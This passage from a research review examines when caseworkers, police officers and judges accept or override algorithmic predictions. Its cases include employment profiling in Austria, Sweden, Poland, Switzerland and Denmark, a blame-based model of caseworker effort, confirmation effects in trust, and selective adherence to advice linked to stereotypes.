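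Other overrides, including some in very simple cases, occur because the tool predicts a child's likely future, while the screener must decide what the law requires after a particular call. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial of a similar tool, points out that a clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the child has no child welfare history, but a long history does not justify one if the new allegation falls short of the legal standard. A screener who sees a low score in the first case and a high score in the second should override both.

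Complexity may still affect whether workers follow the score. A long family history can make a report harder to judge and also raise its score, so complex reports may get high scores more often than simple ones. To separate the effects, researchers could compare reports with the same score but different levels of complexity, measured before the team sees the score. The Douglas County recordings contain one such measure, the length of the initial discussion, but only two decisions changed, which is too few for a useful comparison.

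## When do employment caseworkers act on predictions about jobseekers?

In Allegheny County, a very high score seemed to affect screeners more because the office attached a rule to it. Employment offices also attach consequences to profiling, which predicts how long a jobseeker will stay unemployed. An agency may use the prediction to decide who can join a programme, require extra work from caseworkers who disagree with it, or let supervisors compare it with what later happened. These measures can change what caseworkers do without changing what they think of the prediction.

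### How a record becomes a category

However good a profiling system's estimates of jobseekers' prospects are, the agency still has to make policy choices about where to set the cut-offs between groups and what support each group can get.

*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes two predictions that Austria's public employment service planned to make about jobseekers. People with more than a 66 percent chance of at least three months' work in the next seven months would go into group A. People with less than a 25 percent chance of at least six months' work in the next two years would go into group C, and everyone else into group B. The service meant to spend the most on group B because, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for the other two groups. A jobseeker whose two-year chance fell from 26 to 24 percent could therefore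 lose access to costly training.

Sweden's *Prepare and Match* programme, which offers training or guidance from a provider the jobseeker chooses, also targets people with middling chances of finding work. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* describes how a neural network, trained on 1.1 million past profiles, estimates a jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. The software combines this estimate with how long the person has been unemployed and classes them as too near the job market, suitable, or too far away. The agency adjusts the cut-offs to fit its budget, so a jobseeker could get a different result a month later even if their circumstances hadn't changed.

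According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, job centres in Poland scored each piece of information about a jobseeker from 0 to 8, and the total determined which of three profiles the person received. Frontline staff collected some of the information in a computer-based interview. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 preset answers, according to HIIG, a German internet research institute. Someone held back by both debt and anxiety would have only one recorded as the main obstacle. About a third of unemployed people received the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help.

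In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, by contrast, the software predicted how many days a person would take to find work but did not recommend any action. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) explains that the canton wanted caseworkers to give more support to people at risk of long unemployment. Caseworkers who acted on a forecast of long unemployment would therefore have given more help in Fribourg, but often less in the other three systems.

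### Four ways to disagree

The systems also differed in what a caseworker had to do to depart from the output.

| System | What the caseworker saw | How to depart from it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | One of three profiles | Correct the profile | Ended in 2019 |
| Austria | A calculated value and one of three groups | Correct the value | Abandoned before it became compulsory |
| Sweden | A recommendation and ten ranked factors | Ask a special group to overturn a refusal | In use as of October 2023 |
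| Fribourg | A predicted length of unemployment | No recommendation to override | Temporary; experiment ran in 2013 and 2014 |

Putri and Syahrina's review gives the clearest override rate, which is under 4 percent in Poland. Austria's system never went into compulsory use, so it has no override rate from normal operation. Fribourg's caseworkers had nothing to override, so researchers had to examine whether the prediction influenced what caseworkers did next.

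Legal objections helped determine what happened to both the Polish and the Austrian systems. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the country's Human Rights Commissioner referred profiling to the Constitutional Court, mainly because parliament had not specified in law what data the tool could use. Austria's employment service had developed its tool since 2016 and planned to make it compulsory from January 2021, according to the country's high administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023). The data protection authority banned it in August 2020. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service won its case in 2025 but had already deleted everything connected with the tool. The service's head said it would not revive the project.

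### Why Polish caseworkers rarely said no

AlgorithmWatch reports that in the Polish government's evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. These figures are shares of job centres, while the override rate is a share of cases, but together they suggest that caseworkers relied heavily on the profiles despite low acceptance of them.

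Automation bias is a poor explanation for why caseworkers who were critical of the profiling tool were so reluctant to correct its profiles, since people prone to that bias would presumably think well of the tool. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study this reluctance, looking at ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, managers, working conditions, and how caseworkers saw their own responsibility for the decision.

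*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) develops this into a framework with four kinds of conditions that affect how well caseworkers can oversee a system: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The framework focuses on the setting in which caseworkers work, whereas earlier research mostly attributed over-reliance on these systems to the limits of human thinking.

Each condition might discourage a correction. If the policy doesn't make clear when a correction is legitimate, leaving the profile alone is safer. A manager can discourage corrections further, and a caseworker with people waiting may have no time to justify one. Professional norms affect whether she regards the profile as her own decision or the computer's. If the technology doesn't show which answer produced a result, she can hardly dispute it.

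Polish caseworkers also worked around the system without openly correcting it, which makes the official override rate hard to interpret. Suppose a caseworker who disagrees with a profile can get a different one by choosing another of the 22 preset answers. If she does this in ten cases out of 100 and formally corrects another four, the official override rate is 4 percent, although she changed the tool's original result in 14 cases. The ten workarounds are recorded as agreement. Danish caseworkers similarly used unwritten labels that changed how clients were treated but left the official categories intact.

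### The cost of an override

In Sweden, the agency told caseworkers to follow the recommendation in most cases. Caseworkers had to contact a special working group if they wanted to enrol someone the tool had rejected. Some said in interviews that they were reluctant to do so because the group rarely allowed exceptions.

This could keep overrides rare even among caseworkers who often disagree with the tool. If a request takes half an hour and the group grants one in ten, each successful override takes five hours on average. A caseworker might reasonably spend that time helping other jobseekers instead. How often caseworkers overrule the tool also doesn't show whether jobseekers benefit when they do.

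Making a good case to the group would also be difficult. The screen ranks ten factors but doesn't explain how each one affected the result, and one caseworker complained that staff sometimes could not understand "what tilts the scale". The software always lists the length of unemployment first, even when another factor mattered more. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* gives the example of a 50-year-old who has been out of work for two weeks and has a 40 percent chance of finding a job. The tool classes this person as too near the job market, and may list age as a reason even though age lowered the estimated chance of work.

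The caseworker signs the agency's letter to the jobseeker, but the software generates the reasons in it, and the agency tells caseworkers not to change them. A caseworker can therefore sign an explanation she doesn't understand.

Austria's rules encouraged caseworkers to disagree with the model's predictions. They had to interview each jobseeker first, and their training covered things the model left out, such as motivation, housing and debt. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court that finally approved the system found that caseworkers were "authorized or even obliged" to depart from the calculated value when their own assessment differed. The software could not undo their corrections. Offices could also monitor changes and step in if caseworkers routinely accepted the result, whereas Allegheny County's managers watched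 for too many overrides.

The Austrian data protection authority had argued that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations anyway. The court saw no sign that caseworkers would do so, given the guidelines and controls. But the court was mainly judging the system's design. If checking and correcting a value had taken ten minutes and accepting it ten seconds, a busy caseworker might have accepted most values even though she was formally free to change them.

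### A prediction for half the jobseekers

The Fribourg experiment provides stronger evidence because chance determined which predictions caseworkers saw. It covered 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. At the first meeting, the caseworker assessed things like the jobseeker's motivation, self-confidence and applications, and estimated how long the person would take to find work. The software predicted the length of unemployment from about 250 variables, drawn from her assessments and official records. It then showed her the prediction for a random half of her clients, on a coloured scale called a barometer.

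Arni and Körtner could therefore compare how the same caseworkers treated similar jobseekers with and without a prediction. They followed the jobseekers in administrative records and, about three months later, asked caseworkers for a new estimate.

The tool was very inaccurate. Its predictions explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3 percent. Both were too optimistic, the tool by 65 days on average and the caseworkers by 82. About 60 percent of the predictions would have moved the caseworker's estimate in the right direction, perhaps largely because the tool was a little less optimistic.

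Seeing a prediction only modestly changed caseworkers' later estimates. This part of the evidence is limited because caseworkers completed both surveys for only 37 percent of the jobseekers, and by the second survey they had learned a lot from the jobseekers' search.

What caseworkers did changed more clearly. Arni and Körtner's estimates imply these effects of showing the prediction, in percentage points:

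| Predicted unemployment | Second meeting within 30 days | Found work within 3 months | Found work within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | +5.9 | +6.6 | +5.0 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.1 | −0.8 | +2.7 |
| More than 180 days | −1.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

Caseworkers held more early meetings with people who had short predictions, the opposite of what the canton wanted. These people also found work sooner. The difference between the short and middle groups was statistically significant for early meetings and for work within three months, but not for work at 12 months, so the experiment gives little evidence of a lasting advantage for the short group.

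Caseworkers did not clearly change how many applications they required, how often they imposed sanctions, or whom they sent to programmes. Jobseekers predicted to have short spells of unemployment sent about as many applications as before but seemed willing to accept somewhat lower pay, although that estimate is uncertain. There was no clear evidence that they later earned less or returned to unemployment more often.

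The extra meetings alone can't account for the faster exits. Early meetings rose by 5.9 points, so even if every extra meeting had led to a job, exits would have risen by only 5.9 points, less than the estimated 6.6. Some of the difference may be chance. Caseworkers may also have made other efforts that the records didn't capture, such as phoning employers or preparing better for meetings.

Such efforts plausibly matter. Rasmussen (2021), in *Empirical Essays on the Effectiveness of Active Labor Market Policies*, used the fact that many Danish job centres assign clients to caseworkers by birthday, which is close to random. A caseworker one standard deviation better than average shortened a client's unemployment by about a week. The better caseworkers tended to meet clients earlier and more often.

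Among Fribourg jobseekers whose caseworkers saw no prediction, those with short and middle predictions were about equally likely to find work within three months. So caseworkers gave extra attention to people whom the tool had often wrongly labelled promising. Following the canton's plan would not have worked well either, because the tool was poor at identifying people at risk.

### Why an easy case can be riskier for the caseworker

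Arni and Körtner's explanation is that a prediction makes failure harder to excuse. Suppose a jobseeker is still unemployed after six months. Without a prediction, a supervisor can't easily tell whether the caseworker did too little or the case was hard. If the software predicted 60 days of unemployment, the case looks easy and the caseworker looks responsible. If it predicted 250 days, the supervisor would expect the jobseeker to still be unemployed.

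Swiss caseworkers had some reason to worry about this. The authorities rated employment offices on an index. The number of daily benefit payments made up 50 percent of it, long-term unemployment and exhausted benefits 20 percent each, and repeat registrations 10 percent. In an earlier survey, 23 percent of caseworkers had written targets linked to the index, and another 57 percent had supervisors who discussed the measures with them less formally.

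The researchers express their explanation as a formula for what a caseworker gains or loses from an effort $e$ between 0 and 1:

$$\pi(e) = -\alpha\, b(1-e) - \frac{\beta}{2}e^2 - \gamma\,\mathbf{1}\{b(1-e) > \kappa p\}$$

Here $b$ is how many days of unemployment the caseworker expects without extra effort, and $p$ is the algorithm's prediction. Effort $e$ reduces the expected time to $b(1-e)$. The first term is the caseworker's concern about long unemployment, and the second is the burden of her effort. The third is the blame she receives if the expected time exceeds $\kappa p$, the time her supervisor considers reasonable. The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the three terms.

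When the caseworker sees no prediction, the third term drops out and the best effort is $\alpha b/\beta$ (as long as this is below 1). This effort rises with the expected length of unemployment, so caseworkers give the most help to the hardest cases, as the canton intended.

A visible prediction adds a deadline. If the caseworker expects unemployment to last longer than the deadline, the least effort that avoids blame is

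$$e_{\min} = 1 - \frac{\kappa p}{b}$$

Suppose the caseworker expects 100 days and the supervisor treats the prediction as the deadline, so $\kappa = 1$. If the prediction is 80 days, she has to cut the expected time by 20 percent, and if it is 50 days, by 50 percent. If it is 120 days, she doesn't have to cut it at all. The shorter the prediction, the more effort she needs to meet the deadline.

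A second version of the model accounts for the effect of luck on when someone finds work, so effort only changes the chance of missing the deadline. Effort then reduces the risk of blame most when the deadline is tight but within reach. If the prediction is 60 days and the caseworker expects 70, a little extra help could make the difference. If she expects 250, she would have to cut the time by 76 percent, and may decide that she will miss the deadline whatever she does. The model therefore predicts the largest response when both the tool and the caseworker expect a short search.

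Arni and Körtner contrast this with Alex Albright's research on bail, in which judges could follow an algorithm's recommendation and avoid some of the blame if the defendant reoffended. A predicted outcome can instead expose a person to blame if they fail to achieve it. Fear of blame could therefore lead a Swedish caseworker to accept a refusal and a Swiss one to book another meeting, even if both have the same opinion of the software.

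### Do caseworkers just prefer promising clients?

A simpler explanation is cream-skimming, where staff focus on clients who seem likely to succeed. Staff may find these clients more pleasant to work with and think that placing them is a better use of time.

That explanation seems incomplete, because it implies that caseworkers would favour promising clients even without the tool. Arni and Körtner had asked caseworkers for their own estimates. In the half of cases without a visible prediction, caseworkers were no more likely to hold an early second meeting with people they expected to find work quickly. The national guidelines also recommended fewer meetings for such people, with at least one every two months for someone readily employable and one or two a month for someone with slight obstacles.

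The results for different combinations of prediction and caseworker estimate mostly fit the blame model. The researchers' figures imply these changes in the chance of an early second meeting, again in percentage points:

| | Caseworker expects up to 90 days | Caseworker expects 91 to 180 days | Caseworker expects more than 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool predicts up to 90 days | +12.9 | 0.0 | +5.9 |
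| Tool predicts 91 to 180 days | +5.5 | −7.0 | −2.2 |
| Tool predicts more than 180 days | −3.6 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

The largest increase came where both expected a short search, as the model predicts. The 7-point drop in the middle is harder to explain, because in the model a deadline can give a caseworker a reason to work harder but never to do less. Caseworkers may have spent more time on the apparently easy cases and had less left for others. The model leaves out this possibility because it treats each jobseeker separately and puts no limit on the caseworker's total hours.

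A weaker form of cream-skimming could also explain the result. A caseworker may want to concentrate on promising clients but not trust her own guess enough to act on it. When the tool agrees with her, she becomes more confident and books the meeting. This would produce the large increase in the first cell even if caseworkers didn't fear blame. The experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers didn't measure how certain caseworkers were. They also didn't ask caseworkers which clients they thought would benefit most from help.

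The blame model also assumes that supervisors saw the predictions and used them to judge results, which the researchers did not measure. A direct test would be to show caseworkers every prediction but show supervisors only a random half. If caseworkers make the extra effort to avoid blame, they should make it only when the supervisor can see that the case was predicted to be easy.

### When caseworkers refuse the paperwork

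Fribourg's caseworkers also resisted the tool, mainly because of the work it required. They found the questionnaire cumbersome and slow, and it repeated information they already had to record elsewhere. At first, they largely refused to complete it. Supervisors then issued instructions that made it almost compulsory, and after a training session in September 2013, participation settled at about 90 percent.

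Caseworkers' opinion of the predictions need not have changed between the first months, when a researcher measuring use might have diagnosed algorithm aversion, and November, when a researcher might have reported broad acceptance. They could have thought the forecasts interesting and the form a waste of time, or thought both worthless and completed the form because their supervisor insisted.

Time pressure can therefore lead caseworkers either to avoid a tool or to comply with it. Busy caseworkers in Fribourg had a reason to avoid the tool because using it took extra work, while those in Sweden had a reason to comply because overruling a refusal took extra work. A survey that asked both groups whether they trusted the software would miss this difference. The difference would not depend on complexity either, since the form takes time even for a simple case, although an override may take longer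 to justify when the reasons are complicated.

Targets can similarly lead caseworkers either to ignore a prediction or to act on it. A caseworker whose office must cut benefit payments might ignore a warning about long-term unemployment if she thinks a little help would get an easier client off benefits sooner. If she instead had a target for reducing long-term unemployment, she might act on the warning even if she doubted it.

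### What happened when Denmark told people their risk

Denmark gives the prediction to jobseekers as well as caseworkers. Its tool uses administrative records and a survey to identify newly unemployed people with a high risk of staying unemployed for more than six months. The model is a decision tree, which sorts people using a series of questions. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* describes a version with only five variables, in which anyone who was not confident of finding a job received a risk score of 83 percent, whatever their other answers. A caseworker who sees a high-risk flag may therefore be learning mainly that the client is pessimistic about finding a job.

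Rasmussen, Nikolaj Harmon and Robert Mahlstedt estimated the effect of the flag by comparing people just below and just above the ages at which the tree's prediction changed. Those ages were 28 or 29 for some people and 54 or 56 for others. People on either side of such an age should be almost identical, apart from the flag.

A high-risk flag reduced the chance of still being unemployed after six months by an estimated 14 percentage points in the younger group and 5 in the older one. The effect appeared mostly between the fourth and sixth months and disappeared by the twelfth. The researchers found no significant increase in employment, working hours or wages, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an increase in employment. Some people may have left unemployment benefits and supported themselves or claimed a different benefit.

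The method's standard checks also suggested that people on either side of the age limits may have differed in other ways, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion. Even if the effect is real, caseworkers may have contributed little to it. A jobseeker who learns that she is at high risk might apply more widely or take a job she would otherwise have refused, without her caseworker doing anything differently. A study could separate the two responses by showing the prediction to only the caseworker in some cases and only the jobseeker in others.

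## Do caseworkers trust accurate advice or advice that agrees with them?

In the Fribourg experiment, Arni and Körtner found the largest increase in early meetings when the caseworker and the tool both expected a short job search. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues never heard a child protection team criticise a score that matched the team's own view. Both findings suggest another reason caseworkers seem to accept algorithms for simple decisions. They may accept advice that agrees with them, and agreement may be more common when a decision is easy.

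An agency choosing where to use a tool needs to know whether caseworkers accept advice because the decision is simple or because the advice agrees with them. If simplicity is the reason, they should accept software's advice on refunds, which are simple decisions, even when it corrects them. But if they accept only advice that agrees with them, they will resist the software's corrections, even though only corrections can improve a refund decision.

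### Where to wait for the robbers

In May and June 2021, Selten and colleagues tested how Dutch police officers responded to AI recommendations that confirmed or contradicted their usual professional view. In one scenario, two people had robbed a cash machine and driven off in a fast car. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted their escape route and recommended where the officer could help close off the area, either at a motorway entrance or at another location. Officers had told the researchers in interviews that such robbers almost always escape by motorway, so the first recommendation confirmed the usual view and the second contradicted it. The other scenarios involved a burglary near the German border and a stabbing.

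The researchers randomly varied which place the system recommended and whether it gave a reason, such as "suspects of robberies often flee via the highway". They invited about 400 officers, and 124 completed at least one scenario, which produced 294 answers. Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice contradicted the usual view | 4.73 | 4.98 |
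| Advice confirmed the usual view | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Advice that agreed with officers raised their trust by about 0.38 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations raised it by about 0.13 points, but the interval (−0.13 to 0.40) includes zero, so they may have made no difference. The explanations were only a sentence long, and evidence that the system had been right in similar cases might have persuaded officers more.

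Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought. That seems too strong, because even contradictory advice scored almost 5 out of 7. But the experiment may also understate the effect of agreement. The researchers used interviews with other officers to decide which advice was confirming, and some participants probably preferred the other location.

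Officers were more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more, and each extra point of trust multiplied the odds by about 1.28. In the researchers' simpler regression, raising trust from the average for contradictory advice to the average for confirming advice increases the predicted chance of following it from about 57 to 59 percent. The difference in trust was therefore too small to change many decisions on its own.

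### What would they have done without advice?

Selten and colleagues don't report whether officers followed confirming advice more often than contradictory advice, and that comparison could mislead. Suppose 70 percent of officers would choose the motorway without advice. If they all ignored the system, they would still "follow" it 70 percent of the time when it recommended the motorway and 30 percent of the time when it recommended the other place. If either recommendation instead raised the share of officers choosing the recommended place by ten percentage points, the rates would be 80 and 40 percent. The gap would still be 40 points, even though the contradictory advice was just as persuasive as the confirming advice.

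Measuring persuasion requires a group that decides without advice. The police experiment had one, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because they couldn't use it to test their hypotheses about trust.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well. Some decided alone, while others received advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

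Participants' preferences for certain kinds of applicant affected their choices about equally with and without an AI. The researchers conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But the similar effect without an AI suggests that many of them chose the applicant they would have chosen anyway.

Advice could also lead people to choose against their inclination. Participants who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those advised by the generic AI favoured men. But the advice had limited influence overall. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's advice.

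### Stereotypes and the childcare benefits scandal

A caseworker's prior belief may be a stereotype instead of professional knowledge. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, studied this with decisions about employing schoolteachers in the Netherlands. In their first study, 605 citizens saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or human experts, that other evidence contradicted. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the experts, so the researchers found no automation bias. Participants may still have given the prediction too much weight, if they did so equally for both sources.

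The second study, with 904 citizens, again found no automation bias. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence occurred with both human and algorithmic advice.

Selective adherence could make decisions unfair even if the algorithm treats everyone alike. Suppose an algorithm recommends ending the contracts of ten minority teachers and ten others with identical records. If a school board follows the advice for eight of the minority teachers and five of the others, the outcome is discriminatory, but an audit of the algorithm's recommendations would not reveal the discrimination.

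Alon-Barkat and Busuioc later added a third study, with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made the civil servants wary.

In that scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It ordered many to repay all the childcare benefit they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over errors as small as a missing signature. An algorithm scored applications to decide which ones staff should check, and it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report, the staff who checked these applications did not learn why a score was high. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

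The third study took place shortly after the scandal, so the civil servants may well have been more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms. But they also differed from the citizens in training and experience, and they may have been more careful to appear unprejudiced in a survey. The study can't separate these explanations because it surveyed civil servants only after the scandal. Repeating it in a country without a similar scandal would help.

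The police officers also answered within months of the government's resignation, yet they still trusted advice more when it agreed with them. This is compatible with the wariness explanation, because the scandal was a warning about nationality and fraud scores and gave officers no reason to doubt their beliefs about escape routes. Awareness of discrimination may therefore weaken stereotypes without making professionals more open to advice that contradicts their experience.

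*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes some evidence from real decisions in American courts. It reports Stevenson and Doleac's (2024) finding that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted whether judges departed from algorithmic sentencing advice. A judge might defend leniency towards a young defendant, but not a harsher sentence because of race. The review suggests that bias against people from other groups may explain the racial difference, though judges may also have known things about these cases that the researchers didn't.

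### Agreement can be a good reason for trust

Trusting advice more when it agrees with you isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose a caseworker makes the right yes-or-no decision with probability $p$, a tool does so with probability $q$, and their errors are independent. If they agree, the probability that the tool is right is

$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}$$

Suppose a caseworker and a tool each get a yes-or-no decision right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The tool is then right about 94 percent of the time when it agrees with her, but only half the time when it disagrees. So even a caseworker who cares only about accuracy should trust advice more when it agrees with her.

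A caseworker makes a mistake if she discounts contradictory advice more than its accuracy justifies. The police experiment can't show whether officers did this, because the researchers did not establish where the robbers would really have gone. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) provides better evidence: experienced forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and this made the forecasters less accurate. Lay people generally gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, but this preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

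The 94 percent figure also assumes that caseworkers and the algorithm make errors independently. Norway's caseworkers nearly always agreed with the algorithm about the people it classed as self-reliant, but both could be relying on the same false "no" to the question about health. Their agreement would then make a mistaken assessment look reliable.

### How agreement can look like a preference for simple decisions

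*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how responsive judges are to an algorithm, and notes that this responsiveness is a lower bound on how often they make the decision it recommends, since some of their own decisions would match it anyway. A simple version of the idea is

$$A = J + (1-J)a$$

Here $J$ is the share of cases in which the caseworker goes along with the tool whatever she would have decided, $a$ is how often her own decision would match it in the remaining cases, and $A$ is the agreement that appears in the records. Some invented figures show how misleading $A$ can be:

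| | Simple cases | Complex cases |
|---|---|---|
| Her own decision would match the tool | 95% | 60% |
| She goes along with the tool regardless | 5% | 30% |
| Agreement in the records | 95% | 72% |

She defers to the tool six times as often in complex cases as in simple ones. A reader who looked only at the last row would conclude instead that she follows it in simple cases and resists it in complex ones.

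Studies of courts show that people can follow algorithmic advice far more often than they change their minds because of it. The review *Man and machine* reports an experiment in which judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for pretrial release decisions, 70 percent of the time. It also covers a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which participants changed their predictions after seeing algorithmic advice in only 7 percent of cases. The people and tasks differed, so the gap is only a rough illustration.

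Agreement may also affect what caseworkers think of a tool. Suppose the tool is right in 95 percent of both simple and complex cases. The caseworker is right in 95 percent of the simple cases and 70 percent of the complex ones, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 10 percent of the simple cases and 32 percent of the complex ones. If she never learns who was right and assumes that she was, she will think the tool is wrong about three times as often in complex cases as in simple ones, although it is equally accurate in both. The tool would actually be right in 89 percent of their disagreements about complex cases.

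In simple cases, a caseworker may come to trust a tool without ever testing it. If almost every travel refund claim in her office is valid, a tool that approved every claim would agree with her almost every time, and she would learn very little about how it handles invalid ones.

Caseworkers could sincerely describe all this as a preference for using algorithms in simple work. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals studied by Gaudeul and colleagues said they were more willing to accept AI support for trivial decisions, and that they were better than an AI at judging how the details of an individual case fit together. They may have been right, but they complained that they got no feedback on whether they or the AI had made the better choice, so they had little way of knowing.

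### How much can agreement explain?

The police experiment allows a rough estimate. Suppose that agreement raises a caseworker's trust by 0.38 points, as it did for the officers, and that she agrees with the tool in 95 percent of simple cases and 60 percent of complex ones. Her average trust would then be higher in simple cases by

$$0.38 \times (0.95-0.60) \approx 0.13$$

points on the seven-point scale. This would be hard to detect in a small survey. Disagreement might matter more to a caseworker who knows the client than to an officer reading about imaginary robbers, but agreement would need a considerably larger effect to explain a strong preference for algorithms in simple decisions.

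Agreement also can't easily explain the results of experiments that varied complexity without showing anyone a recommendation. The public employees in Nagtegaal's study, for example, judged whether an arrangement was fair, so they had no specific advice to agree or disagree with. Agreement could have influenced them only indirectly, if they remembered or imagined cases that a computer got right or wrong. It better explains the opinions that caseworkers form by using a tool every day.

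Complex cases do not always produce disagreement, because a caseworker who has no idea what to decide has no view for the tool to contradict. Allegheny County's screeners told researchers that the score helped when they were unsure, which fits this account. Complexity may therefore make a caseworker more open to advice until she reaches a conclusion. The same advice may influence her less if it arrives after that.

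### Varying complexity and agreement separately

A Danish experiment comes closest to testing the two explanations together. In *Decision-Support Systems at the Frontline*, Niels Bjørn Grund Petersen surveyed 772 social caseworkers in 39 unemployment agencies. Information from a decision-support system changed how caseworkers assessed clients and acted towards them, and the effects differed between simple and complex clients. A preference for advice that agrees with them would not obviously produce that difference on its own. However, the abstract doesn't give the direction of the difference, so the finding could support the view that caseworkers resist advice about complex clients, or the opposite view.

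Petersen also found that information from the system usually made caseworkers less certain of their own assessments, even when it confirmed them. This does not fit well with the idea that people simply find agreement reassuring. A caseworker who was sure that a client would find work may become less sure when the software predicts the same outcome with a probability of only 65 percent. She may also start to wonder whether the prediction reflects something she has overlooked.

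To separate complexity from agreement, researchers could give caseworkers a mixture of simple and complex files with known correct answers. Each caseworker would record a decision and how confident she was. The software would then recommend the same decision or a different one, chosen at random, and she would rate the advice and decide again. The two explanations predict different ratings:

| Case and advice | If only simplicity matters | If only agreement matters |
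|---|---|---|
| Simple, advice agrees | High | High |
| Simple, advice disagrees | High | Low |
| Complex, advice agrees | Low | High |
| Complex, advice disagrees | Low | Low |

The middle two rows are the informative ones, but the first of them rarely occurs in offices. Simple cases usually have an obvious answer, so advice that disagrees with the caseworker will usually be wrong. If the software recommends refusing a plainly valid refund, the caseworker will reject the advice because it is wrong, and we can't tell from her low rating how she reacts to being contradicted.

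The simple files should therefore include some that caseworkers often get wrong through haste, such as a claim that looks a day late although a public holiday extended the deadline. Accurate advice would then contradict many caseworkers, and they could check it in a few seconds. If they still rated it poorly, agreement would be a more convincing explanation of their trust than accuracy.

Some caseworkers should also decide a second time without seeing any advice. People sometimes correct themselves when they reread a file, and without this group the researchers would credit the software with those corrections.

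The experiment would need to be large. If caseworkers made mistakes in 5 percent of the simple files, 100 caseworkers with ten such files each would make about 50 mistakes. If the advice were correct in half of those cases, the researchers would have only about 25 chances to see whether caseworkers accept a correction in a simple case. With as many caseworkers as Petersen recruited, they would have about 190.

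## Do algorithms help less in complex cases?

Caseworkers who resist a tool in a complex case can often reasonably argue that they have information about the client that the software lacks. Researchers have to track clients' outcomes to find out whether acting on that information helps. In a randomised trial in child protection, a risk score helped most in complex cases, even though caseworkers didn't follow it closely. In Swedish employment offices, however, jobseekers did slightly worse when their caseworkers departed from the tool's recommendations more often.

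### The broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic argument for overriding a statistical prediction. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he nearly always goes on this day of the week. Someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Such accidents are too rare to appear in the data behind the formula, but the effect of this one is obvious.

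Meehl did not think this justified letting experts overrule formulas in general. In the studies he reviewed, simple statistical rules usually predicted at least as well as experts. He and his colleagues later argued that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions.

Suppose a hypothetical office has 1,000 yes-or-no cases, including 20 real broken legs. The tool gets all 20 wrong and is right in 80 percent of the rest. A caseworker spots all 20, but she also overrides the tool in 60 ordinary cases that seem exceptional to her. The tool was right in 48 of those 60 and wrong in 12, so she corrects 32 mistakes in total and introduces 48. The office ends up with 16 more mistakes than if she had always followed the tool. If she had overridden only 30 ordinary cases, it would have ended up with two fewer.

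Meehl's example is persuasive partly because a broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question. A caseworker's impression that a mother sounded evasive is hard to verify and far from conclusive. Complex cases probably contain more facts that justify overriding the algorithm than simple cases do, but they also contain more details that a caseworker could mistake for such facts.

Other psychologists wanted judgement to play a larger role. Gordon Allport objected that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80 percent chance of doing so. A group's average may likewise be wrong for a jobseeker with an undisclosed condition, but an expert can only improve on it if they can tell which people differ from the average.

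In child protection, every phone call gives the caseworker details that the algorithm's score leaves out. She therefore has to combine those details with the score in every case, and overriding the score occasionally is not enough.

### A trial with 4,681 children

The February 2026 version of *Better Together?* reports a trial that Grimon and Mills ran in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports about children and had to decide unanimously whether to investigate. After someone read out the full account of the call, a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the risk score.

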